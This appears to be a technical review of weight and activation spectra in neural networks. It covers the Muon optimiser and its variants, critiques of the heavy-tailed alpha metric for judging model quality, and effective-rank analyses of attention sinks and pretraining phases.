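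Olsen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on Shakespeare and two networks on images, a vision transformer and a plain feed-forward network. They used the equation to forecast the eight largest singular values of one layer in the feed-forward network over 800 batches. The forecasts were close until about batch 300, when the heavy tail began to form.

The steady state they derive has the same weakness. Its formula is a power of σ multiplied by exp(−cσ²), which makes large singular values rarer than under any power law, although they describe the distribution as having power-law tails. In their own fit, the formula substantially underestimated the number of large singular values. They suspect the cause is the assumption that noise is equally strong in all directions, which their measurements suggest is false.

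### Outliers with no signal about the target

Both theories describe the overall shape of a spectrum. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) reports a result that makes individual outliers harder to interpret. Demir and Doğan trained two-layer networks on random inputs whose labels depended on only one direction, and split the first weight matrix into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it. Both parts developed outliers, even though the perpendicular part cannot help to predict the label.

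With one example per step, each update to the perpendicular part is a rank-one matrix, vgᵀ times a constant. The vector g is the irrelevant part of the input and points in a new random direction at each step. The vector v has one entry per hidden unit, and each entry depends on the network's error and that unit's weight in the next layer. The error depends on the label, so v has a systematic component that recurs across examples. If v were constant, the updates would add up to v times the sum of the random g's, which is a single rank-one matrix with a meaningless input direction. Demir and Doğan call these outliers "teacher-induced" because the target function (the teacher) makes v coherent across examples, even though the outliers contain no information about the target direction.

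These outliers can be large. In a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the top singular value of the perpendicular part was about 8, compared with a noise edge of 2. Its square was about 40% of the squared strength of the part that had learned the target. The spectrum alone doesn't show which outliers came from the target direction.

Freezing the perpendicular directions at their starting values lowered the test error. This also stopped the perpendicular weights from growing, so preventing the outliers may not account for the whole improvement. The theory covers only synthetic data and batches of one fresh example. Larger batches should weaken the effect, because the random input directions partly cancel when averaged. Some outliers at small batch sizes could therefore come from these random directions, even in networks that perform well.

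### An optimiser that flattens the spectrum

With ordinary gradient descent, a direction ten times stronger in the gradient gets a step ten times larger. Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives every direction a step of the same size. According to Magakyan and colleagues, developers used it to train the large language models Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

For each weight matrix, Muon keeps a running sum of past gradients, called the momentum. If the SVD of the momentum is USVᵀ, Muon replaces all the singular values with 1 and changes the weights by −ηUVᵀ. For embeddings and parameters that aren't matrices, developers use a standard optimiser such as AdamW.

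We can derive this update by asking which small change Δ lowers the loss fastest. To first order, the loss changes by ⟨G, Δ⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries of the gradient and the change. The answer depends on how we limit the size of Δ. If we limit its Frobenius norm, the best choice is proportional to −G, which is ordinary gradient descent. Muon corresponds to limiting the spectral norm, the largest singular value, so that the change cannot alter the layer's output by more than η for any input of length 1. Writing G as a sum of rank-one pieces σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ gives

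⟨G, Δ⟩ = Σ σᵢ uᵢᵀΔvᵢ ≥ −η Σ σᵢ

because uᵢᵀΔvᵢ cannot be below −η. The choice Δ = −ηUVᵀ makes every one of these terms exactly −η, so it reaches the limit.

If the gradient were the matrix A from the first section, with singular values 6.71 and 2.24, UVᵀ would have rows (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). To first order, a step of −ηUVᵀ would lower the loss by η(6.71 + 2.24) = 8.94η, while a gradient step with the same spectral norm would lower it by 50η/6.71 = 7.45η.

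Flattening also reverses the order of learning in the two-layer network of Saxe and colleagues, so the weakest pattern finishes first. Every a and b grows at the same constant rate until it reaches √s, so the patterns with strengths 4, 2 and 1 take times in the ratio 2 : 1.41 : 1. However, the steps don't shrink as a pattern nears its target, so with a fixed learning rate the weights overshoot the target and then bounce around it.

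### Flattening without an SVD

Instead of computing an SVD at every step, Muon uses the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It first divides the momentum by its Frobenius norm, which brings every singular value to 1 or below, and then repeatedly replaces X with

3.4445 X − 4.7750 XXᵀX + 2.0315 XXᵀXXᵀX

These are the default coefficients in PyTorch. If X = USVᵀ, then XXᵀX = US³Vᵀ and (XXᵀ)²X = US⁵Vᵀ, so each step keeps the singular vectors and changes each singular value x to 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. The table shows how a singular value of 0.1 changes over five steps under this polynomial and under a gentler one, 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵.

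| Step | Standard coefficients | Gentler coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

In the standard version, the singular values never converge to 1. Its coefficients make small singular values grow as fast as possible, by a factor of about 3.4 per step, but reduce accuracy near 1. According to a comment in the Muon code, reproduced in the software package NequIP, the final values range from roughly 0.5 to 1.5, and this spread does not hurt the trained model.

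Fast growth matters because most singular values start far below 0.1. Even if all 4,096 singular values of a momentum matrix were equal, dividing by the Frobenius norm would make each of them 1/64, or about 0.016, and a dominant singular value makes the others even smaller. Five standard steps raise a singular value of 0.001 to 0.47, but raise one of 0.0001 only to 0.05. Directions with very small initial singular values therefore remain almost absent from the update.

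### How many directions need flattening?

Magakyan and colleagues tested how much this matters by training models of 77 million to 354 million parameters with exact SVDs. They flattened only the strongest directions of the momentum and dropped the rest from the update. Keeping 90% of the directions worked as well as full Muon, and keeping half was only slightly worse. With a quarter, training needed roughly 10–20% more text to reach the same loss, and with a tenth it needed about twice as much. Training was still less efficient when they used full Muon for the first 125 or 250 steps before switching to a tenth, so the loss of efficiency was not just due to a slow start.

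Larger models had smaller normalised singular values. In layers up to about three quarters of the way through the network, these values shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.25. In the final layer they shrank faster, with an exponent as steep as −0.96 for one feed-forward matrix. Extrapolating from 2.8 billion to 300 billion parameters, Magakyan and colleagues predicted that the median singular value would fall from 0.005 to 0.0014 in a query matrix three quarters of the way through, and from 0.001 to 0.00005 in the final attention output matrix.

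Five standard steps would raise 0.0014 to 0.64, which is good enough, but would raise 0.00005 only to 0.02. DeepSeek-V4 uses eight standard steps followed by two of the gentler ones, which together raise even 0.00005 to 1.00. Most layers may not need the extra computation. The forecast spans a hundredfold increase in model size and is based only on GPT-2-style models, so it is a reason to measure the momentum in a larger model, not a replacement for that measurement.

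### Why flattening helps

At checkpoints of a 64-million-parameter model, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Allocation*, took each singular direction of the momentum separately and estimated the step that would most reduce the loss on text not used for the gradient. The best step was smallest along the strongest direction, where the loss curves most sharply, and several times larger along most of the others. This gap was small at first and grew over the first few hundred training steps. They found the same pattern in a larger model and in one trained with AdamW.

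Ordinary gradient descent therefore takes its largest steps in the directions where the best step is smallest. Adam reduces this imbalance but still moves mostly along the strongest direction. Muon evens out the steps across directions, but all of them must be small enough for the strongest direction.

Wu and colleagues used these measurements to design SAMuon, a variant of Muon that keeps Muon's step size along the strongest direction and takes larger steps along the rest. In models from 124 million to 1 billion parameters, SAMuon needed 13.3% to 24.0% less text than Muon to reach the same loss. This is better evidence than the measurements alone, because it shows that changing the step sizes improved training.

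Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs*, derived a related limit on the learning rate. Gradient descent is sure to lower the loss when its learning rate is below 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. For Muon, the limit is 2/λ times the average singular value of the gradient. At these limits, gradient descent moves the weights by 2σᵢ/λ along the gradient's i-th singular direction, where σᵢ is the corresponding singular value, while Muon moves them by the average of those amounts along every direction. Muon therefore takes smaller steps than gradient descent along directions with above-average singular values and larger steps along those with below-average ones.

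The experiments compared Muon with SGD only on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Muon remained stable at learning rates where SGD diverged, but the same learning rate means a different step size for each method. Given that difference and the small image model, the result is weak evidence about language models.

Muon also has a drawback under this formula. Its limit shrinks with the gradients as a model approaches a minimum of the loss, while the limit for gradient descent does not. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer*, reached the same conclusion from a different model of training. They then trained a 250-million-parameter language model for 20,000 steps. Switching from Muon to AdamW after 16,000, 18,000 or 19,000 steps gave a lower final loss than using Muon throughout, even when they gradually reduced the learning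 rate in the Muon runs.

An optimiser's performance depends on more than how accurately it flattens the spectrum. *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* (2025) found that SOAP, which applies Adam's rescaling in a rotated set of axes, made more progress per step than Muon, even though Muon flattens the spectrum more accurately. The paper attributes the difference to SOAP's use of the past variability of gradients to set its step sizes.

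### When full flattening is too much

Muon discards the singular values of the momentum, which might contain useful information. *Muon^p* (Dong and Sawin, 2026) keeps part of this information by replacing the momentum's singular value decomposition, USVᵀ, with USᵖVᵀ, where p is between 0 and 1. Setting p = 1 gives ordinary gradient descent, and p = 0 gives Muon. With p = 1/3, a direction whose singular value is 27 times larger gets a step 3 times larger.

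This update is also steepest descent with a limit on the Schatten norm of the change, which is the q-th root of the sum of the q-th powers of its singular values, with q = 1 + 1/p. Setting p = 1 gives q = 2, the Frobenius norm, and as p approaches 0 the norm approaches the spectral norm. For p = 1/3, Dong and Sawin scale G down, start from X = G, and repeatedly add a multiple of G − XXᵀX to X. X stops changing when each of its singular values is the cube root of the matching one in G.

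They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on two sets of maths problems and counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was correct. They repeated the experiment with a model they had pretrained using Muon.

| Model and task | AdamW | Muon | Muon^p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B, GSM8K | 46.4% | 41.8% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3 1B, Numina | 40.8% | 39.7% | 42.4% |
| Pretrained with Muon, GSM8K | 11.4% | 8.1% | 12.9% |
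| Pretrained with Muon, Numina | 9.1% | 5.7% | 10.5% |

Muon did worst in every row. Meta trained Llama 3 with AdamW, so a mismatch between optimisers could have explained the first two rows, but not the last two. Muon^p's advantage over AdamW was less consistent on other text. Its perplexity was lower after fine-tuning on legal documents (2.49 against 2.59), but the two were almost equal on general web pages.

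Dong and Sawin found that pretraining, unlike fine-tuning, benefits from updates that use the full spectrum. This may be because a small fine-tuning set contains only a few patterns worth learning, so many of the weak directions in its gradients are noise. Muon takes the same size step along these directions as along the strong ones. For pretraining, by contrast, SAMuon's results suggest that steps along the weak directions should be even larger than Muon makes them.

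## Does the shape of a weight spectrum tell how good a model is?

Many large trained networks have heavy-tailed weight spectra, and in the small AlexNet of the previous section, heavier tails went with higher accuracy. Charles Martin, Michael Mahoney and their colleagues built on such results to develop a broader theory called heavy-tailed self-regularisation. They argue that we can judge how well trained a network is from its weights alone. For each layer, they fit a power law, λ^(−α), to the density of the large eigenvalues λ of WᵀW. A smaller α means a heavier tail. According to the theory, well-trained layers have an α between about 2 and 6, and within this range lower is better.

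This would be useful if it worked, because people often download a model without its training or test data. WeightWatcher, an open-source program that Martin and his colleagues use in their studies, fits alpha for every layer. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes its use on an 11-billion-parameter Polish language model during preference training, a late stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The developers ran WeightWatcher on successive versions of the model and used alpha to help adjust the training and choose between versions.

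### Fitting a power law

Suppose the tail starts at an eigenvalue λ₀ and contains k larger ones. A power law that starts there has the density

p(λ) = ((α − 1)/λ₀) · (λ/λ₀)^(−α)

To find the alpha that makes the observed eigenvalues most likely, we take the logarithm of the product of their densities, differentiate it with respect to α and set the result to zero. This gives

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ₀)

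where the sum runs over the k eigenvalues in the tail. For a tail that starts at 1 and contains the values 2, 4 and 8, the logarithms add up to 4.16, so alpha is 1 + 3/4.16 = 1.72.

We still have to choose where the tail starts. WeightWatcher tries many starting points and, for each, computes alpha and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the actual share of tail eigenvalues below any given value and the share the fitted law predicts. It keeps the starting point with the smallest distance. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) shows this search for one layer of the image classifier VGG19, where two quite different starting points fit almost equally well. Some other methods instead use a fixed number of the largest eigenvalues, a version known as the Hill estimator.

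The starting point hardly affects alpha when the spectrum is an exact power law, because every part of the tail has the same exponent, but it can change alpha a great deal for any other spectrum. The table gives the alpha that the formula produces for large matrices of pure noise, whose spectra have no power-law tail.

| Eigenvalues treated as the tail | Square noise matrix | Noise matrix four times as wide as tall |
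|---|---|---|
| Largest half | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Largest tenth | 6.5 | 10.6 |

An untrained square matrix gets a nearly perfect score if we fit a power law to the largest half of its eigenvalues. The fit is poor, since it puts 13% of the tail above the largest eigenvalue that noise can produce. WeightWatcher's distance measure offers some protection because it can detect the poor fit, but a method that uses a fixed number of eigenvalues has no such check.

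### The record on published models

The first large test used more than 50 image classifiers of 15 designs, all trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. In *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, Martin and Mahoney (2019) multiplied each layer's alpha by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averaged the results. This weighted alpha correlated well with the published accuracies within each design. They also found that a layer's weighted alpha is roughly the logarithm of its squared Frobenius norm, so it depends heavily on the size of the weights and only partly on the shape of the spectrum.

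Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, extended the test to hundreds of public models. For four series of image classifiers, the table shows R², the share of the variation in test error that a straight-line fit accounts for.

| Series | Models | Weighted alpha | Largest eigenvalue (log) | Frobenius norm (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
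| VGG | 6 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because three of the series have six models or fewer. The models in a series differ mainly in depth, and the deeper ones are usually more accurate, so any quantity that changes steadily with depth will correlate with accuracy. Weighted alpha had a clear advantage only in ResNet-1K. The wider survey covered 108 of more than 400 models, and its summary included only designs in which the measure and the test error were positively correlated, which leaves out the cases that would count most against the claim.

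For language models, Martin and colleagues compared the original GPT with GPT-2 small, which has the same number of layers but was trained on more and better text. Alpha reached 12 in some of GPT's layers but never exceeded 6 in GPT-2 small. Weighted alpha wrongly ranked GPT as the better model, at 7.0 against 9.6 for GPT-2 small, because many of GPT's layers had unusually small eigenvalues. Among the larger GPT-2 models, the average alpha was 3.82 for medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for XL. Alpha therefore differed between a poorly trained model and a good one, but barely changed between good models of very different sizes.

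### Why 2?

In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs try to derive these measures from statistical physics. They imagine replacing a layer's trained weights with random matrices that have a similar spectrum. They define the layer's quality by the average overlap between these random "students" and the trained "teacher", and express this average in terms of the teacher's eigenvalues.

The derivation needs two main assumptions. The first is that the directions in the tail are enough to reproduce the network's test error. The second is that the eigenvalues in the tail multiply to 1, as 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 do, so their logarithms add up to 0. The second assumption can be used to check a layer without fitting a power law, and Martin and Hinrichs found that it holds best in layers whose alpha is close to 2. They tested the theory in detail on a small three-layer network and also checked the second assumption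 on large pretrained models.

An exponent alpha of 2 is also a mathematical boundary, because an unbounded power law has an infinite mean when alpha is 2 or less. In a real matrix, this means that a few eigenvalues dominate the total. Martin and Hinrichs interpret an alpha below 2 as a sign that the layer may be slightly overfitted, or adapted too closely to its training examples.

Neither assumption is safe for large language models. Staats and colleagues found that deleting the smallest singular values from Pythia's feed-forward matrices did more damage than deleting ones from the middle, so the tail alone is not enough for these matrices. The product condition depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying every weight by 1.1 leaves alpha unchanged but multiplies each eigenvalue by 1.21, so the product over a tail of 100 eigenvalues would go from 1 to about 190 million. The condition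 therefore needs a fixed convention for scaling the matrix to be meaningful, and in a real network the next layer can often undo such a rescaling.

Alpha ignores the overall scale of a matrix, but rescaling separate feed-forward rows could still give two equivalent copies of a model different alphas.

### Are the tails really power laws?

The physicist Didier Sornette's rule of thumb is that a power law is meaningful only if it holds over at least a hundredfold to thousandfold range. Weight matrices can rarely meet this standard. If a tail has k eigenvalues, the largest is typically around k^(1/(α−1)) times the smallest, which is only ten times for 1,000 eigenvalues and an α of 4. Over such a short range, many curves that are not power laws also look straight on a log-log plot.

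Short tails also make alpha imprecise. For k independent values, its standard error is about (α − 1)/√k, so a tail of 50 eigenvalues with an alpha of 4 has an error of about 0.4. This is only a rough guide, because eigenvalues repel each other and are not independent, but it suggests that small differences between single layers mean little. Martin and Hinrichs regard values above 6 as uninformative because so little of the tail is left to measure. They also report that 80–90% of layers in large, well-trained models have an alpha between 2 and 6. Checking whether a layer falls in this range can therefore flag a few bad layers but does little to rank the rest.

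Thamm and colleagues applied the Hill estimator and significance tests to image classifiers and concluded that most of the tails were not power laws. Martin and Hinrichs replied to one such negative result by saying that the researchers probably did not fit alpha and the start of the tail together. That objection to the method is fair, but a joint fit finds the best available power law even when the tail does not follow one.

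A measure of a spectrum's shape can be useful even if the formula behind it is wrong. In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) fitted three kinds of curve to the spectra of transformers: a power law, a power law with an exponential cut-off, and a plain exponential. The plain exponential has no heavy tail, yet its decay rate had the highest median correlation with the models' performance during training. The shape of the spectrum was related to performance in these models, but not because the eigenvalues followed a power law.

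### Test error and the generalisation gap

Yang and colleagues also found a reason why measures of quality had seemed to conflict. A model's test error is its training error plus the generalisation gap, the extra error it makes on new examples. Suppose model A has a training error of 10% and a gap of 5 points, while model B has a training error of 2% and a gap of 8 points. A measure that perfectly ranks models by gap would rank A above B, although B makes fewer mistakes on new data (10% against 15%).

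To separate the two, they trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, varying the amount of data, learning rate, width and depth. They compared 28 measures with the BLEU score, which rates a translation by its overlap with a human one. Measures of weight size mostly tracked the gap and often ranked the models' performance backwards. Measures of spectral shape tracked performance much better. They could also be used to follow a single model through training, and one showed when a model trained without dropout, a common safeguard, began to overfit.

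This is the strongest evidence for shape measures, because the models were transformers and the researchers controlled how they differed. But the result holds only for reasonably well-tuned models. When Yang and colleagues included models trained with very large learning rates, the overall trend reversed. They advise leaving out such poorly trained models, but that requires already knowing which models are poorly trained, which is what a measure without test data is supposed to help us find out.

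### When a trend reverses

In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) found a similar reversal in about 150 image classifiers from a contest to predict accuracy. They divided the networks into ten groups. Networks in the same group had the same depth but differed in settings such as batch size and weight decay. In every group, a lower average alpha went with higher accuracy. But in one of the contest's two tasks, when the groups were pooled, networks with a higher average alpha were more accurate. Such a reversal when groups are combined is called Simpson's paradox.

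The strength of the relation also varied. Averaged over the groups, ranking by alpha put about 70% of pairs of networks in the right order in the first task and about 81% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. In the weakest group, the figure was only 55%. Weighted alpha, which had the best record on published models, removed the paradox in the second task, but in the first it did slightly worse than guessing within the groups.

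Martin and Mahoney suggest that the size of the weights reflects large changes in design, while alpha reflects finer changes in training. Weighted alpha combines the two, which would explain why it worked across published models. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data. Someone choosing between two downloaded language models usually faces differences in design, data and training at once, which is when alpha is least reliable. Martin and colleagues also urge caution when comparing very different architectures.

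### Correcting for the shape of the matrix

The noise table above shows another problem: a square noise matrix and a rectangular one have different alphas, although neither contains anything learned. This affects comparisons within a single transformer, where the attention output matrix is often square and the feed-forward matrices are not.

*Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a correction called FARMS. It cuts each matrix into overlapping blocks with the same ratio of height to width, usually square, computes the eigenvalues of every block, and fits alpha to the pooled eigenvalues. If the weights were pure noise, every layer would then get about the same alpha.

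The researchers tested the correction on methods that use alpha to treat layers differently. AlphaPruning deletes a larger share of the weights in layers with a higher alpha, on the theory that these layers have learned less. TempBalance gives such layers a higher learning rate. These tests are more informative than correlations across finished models, because the researchers use alpha to decide how to change a model and then measure the result. The table shows the perplexity of LLaMA 7B after pruning. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, and SparseGPT also adjusts the weights that remain.

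| Weights deleted | Pruning method | AlphaPruning | AlphaPruning with FARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Magnitude | 231.8 | 173.5 |
| 70% | SparseGPT | 18.7 | 18.5 |
| 80% | SparseGPT | 96.0 | 79.4 |

FARMS helped most where the model was badly damaged. Even the improved perplexity there, 79.4, is too high to be useful in practice, since the full model's is about 5.7. In the best of the three settings, the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. FARMS also raised the accuracy of a ResNet 18 image classifier trained with TempBalance from 79.0% to 79.4%.

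Block size mattered as well as shape. With 80% of the weights deleted, blocks of 2,000 by 2,000 gave perplexities from 79 to 87, but blocks of 500 by 500 gave 88 to 99, no clear improvement on the 96 without FARMS. One possible reason is that small blocks hide weak signals. In a block containing a fraction f of the rows and columns, a rank-one signal falls to about f times its original strength, while the noise edge falls only to √f times its original value. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with standard noise, this raises the detection threshold from 1 to about 1.4 in blocks of 2,000 and to about 2.9 in blocks of 500. FARMS can therefore remove some of the structure that alpha is meant to detect, along with the bias from the shape of the matrix.

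### A controlled test of effective rank

Researchers can train many models, changing one setting at a time, to test whether a spectrum predicts quality or just reflects how a model was trained. Kulkarni and colleagues did this for the effective rank of the unembedding matrix. Earlier studies had linked a low effective rank in this matrix to poor performance.

Their 108 models follow the design of OLMo, an open family of language models. The models have 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and were trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens of text. The researchers varied the batch size, weight decay, learning rate and how far the learning rate fell by the end of training. They expressed effective rank as a percentage of its maximum.

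Models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among the 28-million-parameter models, those with a loss near 5 had effective ranks from 40% to 80%. Among the 4-million-parameter models, those with a loss of about 6.5 had effective ranks from 10% to 80%. Loss on ordinary text predicted loss on unfamiliar text much better than effective rank did. After fine-tuning on Python code, neither the original loss nor the effective rank reliably predicted performance. Effective rank was more useful for predicting damage from quantisation, at least in the smallest models, where those with a very low effective rank were damaged the most.

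The training settings explain many of the exceptions:

| Change in training | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| More text | Rises | Falls |
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls at first, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Depends on model size |
| Higher learning rate at the end | Rises | Rises |

The correlation between effective rank and performance depends on which models are in the sample, as in the contest data. Effective rank will seem to predict performance very well if the models differ mainly in the amount of training text, but a higher effective rank will go with worse performance if they differ mainly in the final learning rate.

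Kulkarni and colleagues also re-examined the best-known case against low rank. Late in training, Pythia-14M gets worse at predicting text as the effective rank of its unembedding matrix drops sharply. Earlier researchers concluded that the low rank caused the decline. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration, except that its attention and feed-forward blocks run one after the other instead of in parallel. Neither the decline nor the drop in rank occurred. They then trained the OLMo model on less text with small batches, which gave it a low effective rank. Its loss still did not get worse, so a low rank is not enough to cause the decline. The parallel design may be responsible, but they did not test this by changing the Pythia model itself.

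Kulkarni and colleagues measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, not alpha, so their results don't refute the claims made for alpha. Effective rank summarises the whole spectrum, while alpha describes only the tail, and WeightWatcher averages alpha over many layers. But alpha has the same problem, because batch size and learning rate change both the tail and the model's performance. The reversal that Yang and colleagues found at large learning rates shows that alpha can therefore mislead in practice.

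The results may also not carry over to models with billions of parameters. Batch size affected effective rank less in the larger of these small models, so the settings that distort the comparison could matter less at scale, or other settings could distort it instead. Testing alpha properly would require training a set of much larger models on the same data, changing one setting at a time, and checking whether alpha gives any information about model quality beyond the training loss, which developers already have. Until then, alpha is best suited to comparing versions of one model or flagging unusual layers, and different models are better compared by testing what they do.

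## What do the spectra of activations and outputs show?

A model's weights determine what it can compute, but its activations also depend on the text it is reading. Researchers use activation spectra to estimate how many directions a model uses on real text, and how that number changes during training and from layer to layer. These estimates depend heavily on the measurement method.

### Which tokens, which layer, how many samples

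Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 texts per measurement in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. For each text, they took the last layer's vector at the final token, which can draw on the whole text and which the model uses to predict the next token. They then subtracted the mean and computed the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, used every position except the first, in all 28 layers of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Both groups computed effective rank from the eigenvalues, which gives lower figures than using unsquared singular values.

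Too few samples make the effective rank look too small. If a layer has 4,096 coordinates that vary independently with equal variance, its true effective rank is 4,096. The Marchenko–Pastur law predicts an estimate of about 3,340 from 10,000 samples and about 885 from 1,000.

Effective rank also depends on the type of input. In the original Qwen3-0.6B, whose vectors have 1,024 entries, the average effective rank was about 165 on Wikipedia text but only about 50 on time series, which Roger and colleagues fed in as tokens.

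### One large coordinate can hide the rest

Take the same 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and increase the standard deviation of just one of them:

| Standard deviation of one coordinate | Its share of the variance | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 4,096 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 3,759 |
| 100 | 71% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 1.06 |

In the last row, the other 4,095 coordinates vary exactly as much as before.

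Real models contain such coordinates. At a few tokens, often including the first, some entries of the residual stream grow far larger than the rest, and researchers call these massive activations. Suppose one entry is 3,000 at the first token of every 512-token text and close to zero elsewhere. Its variance over all positions is about 17,500, enough to reduce the effective rank to about 8. Leaving out the first position fixes this, but subtracting the mean doesn't, because the entry is large at only one position. Subtracting the mean does remove an entry that is equally large at every token.

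Roger and colleagues left out the first position because it is usually an attention sink, a token that draws a lot of attention regardless of its content. A head's attention weights at each position must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant.

### Attention sinks as outliers

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, explain how a sink can produce an outlier in the spectrum. Let A hold a head's attention weights, with one row for each position that reads and one column for each position it reads from. The head's output is Y = AV, where the rows of V are the value vectors. Kim and colleagues study YYᵀ/d, where d is the number of entries in each value vector. This matrix records how similar the outputs are at different positions, whereas an ordinary activation covariance compares coordinates. If the value entries are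 independent with mean 0 and variance σ², the average of this matrix is

σ²AAᵀ = σ² Σ aⱼaⱼᵀ

where aⱼ is column j of A. Each token that the head reads from contributes one rank-one piece, with strength σ² times the squared length of its column. If all 512 positions give half their attention to the first token, its column has a squared length of 512 × 0.25 = 128. For a token that receives 1% of the attention from each position, the figure is 0.05. The sink's piece therefore stands far above the others, and its direction is the column of attention weights.

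The formula assumes that the sink's value vector is as long as the others. A head that uses the sink to add almost nothing needs a short value vector there, and one a tenth of the usual length would reduce 128 to 1.28. Whether a particular sink produces an outlier therefore has to be measured.

Kim and colleagues compared the spectra of attention outputs just before and just after a gate in a 1-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 16 passages of 512 tokens. The gate multiplies each entry of the attention output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. In earlier work that they cite, this kind of gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Before the gate, the leading eigenvector often lined up with the sink columns far more than a random direction would. After the gate, this alignment was much weaker, less of the variance lay above the noise edge,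 and the effective rank was higher.

The gate weakened sink directions more than others only when the researchers rescaled every coordinate to the same variance. With that rescaling, directions closely aligned with the sinks kept 74% of their strength and weakly aligned ones kept 94.5%. Without it, both groups kept under 5%. If a gate deleted positions independently of the noise, the sink's outlier would vanish once its strength fell below the detection threshold. A learned gate also changes the noise, so for real gates Kim and colleagues prove only that the sink's own contribution shrinks.

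They also trained two versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, one with the gate and one without:

| Measure | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | 0.084 | 0.013 |
| Gradient at the first token's value vector, relative to other tokens | 25.4 | 5.7 |
| Size of massive activations | 320 | 67 |

Because this is an intervention, it is good evidence that the gate reduces all three, but it doesn't show which of the three causes the others. According to one proposal, the sink comes first, every later position that reads from it sends a gradient back to it, and the model develops massive activations in response to this concentrated gradient. Kim and colleagues confirmed part of this chain. When they held the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed and removed the gate from the calculation, the first token's gradient became larger. They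 did not separately test whether that gradient produces massive activations. Other work they cite found that sinks and massive activations often occur together but are distinct.

### Phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues found that the effective rank of a language model's activations goes through three phases during pretraining, the long first stage of training on ordinary text, even though the loss falls fairly steadily. They saw the same phases in saved versions of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion.

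| Phase | Effective rank | What the model does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Falls quickly | Produces repetitive text that ignores the context |
| Entropy-seeking | Rises two- to threefold | Matches the statistics of short phrases more closely |
| Compression-seeking | Falls again | Gets much better at factual questions |

Li and colleagues also fitted a power law in which the i-th largest eigenvalue falls as i^(−a), and the exponent a changed along with effective rank. The alpha in the previous section describes the density of eigenvalues and equals 1 + 1/a. A larger a means a smaller alpha and more variance in the leading directions.

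To measure how closely a model follows short phrases, the researchers compared its probabilities with those of a lookup program. The program finds the longest run of preceding words that also occurs in the training data and counts which words followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, about 89% of these runs were five tokens or shorter. The Pythia models' agreement with the lookup program peaked late in the entropy-seeking phase and then levelled off. Around that point, their accuracy on TriviaQA began to rise sharply. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved through both later phases.

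The timing suggests a connection, but many things change during pretraining, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. The number of phases also isn't fixed, since OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

Their controlled experiments used a much simpler model, a linear layer followed by a linear classifier. It went through all three phases when some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes, as language models do. Removing either condition, or replacing the usual loss for predicting tokens with squared error, eliminated the compression phase. In this model, strong directions grow faster than weak ones, as in the two-layer network of Saxe and colleagues, so the model tends to store rare classes in directions it already uses heavily. These experiments identify causes in the small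 model, but real language models may compress for other reasons.

Li and colleagues also deleted directions from the activations of trained language models. OLMo-2 7B scored 97.0% on SciQ. Without its 10 strongest directions it scored 96.6%, but with only those 10 it scored 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Keeping 50 directions gave 30.8%. They conclude that the model needs the whole spectrum. The comparison is uneven, because keeping 10 directions means deleting more than 4,000. Still, deleting the strongest directions barely lowered accuracy on this test, which counts somewhat against the idea that concentrating variance in them makes a model more capable. A direct test would be to prevent the compression during training and see whether accuracy still rises.

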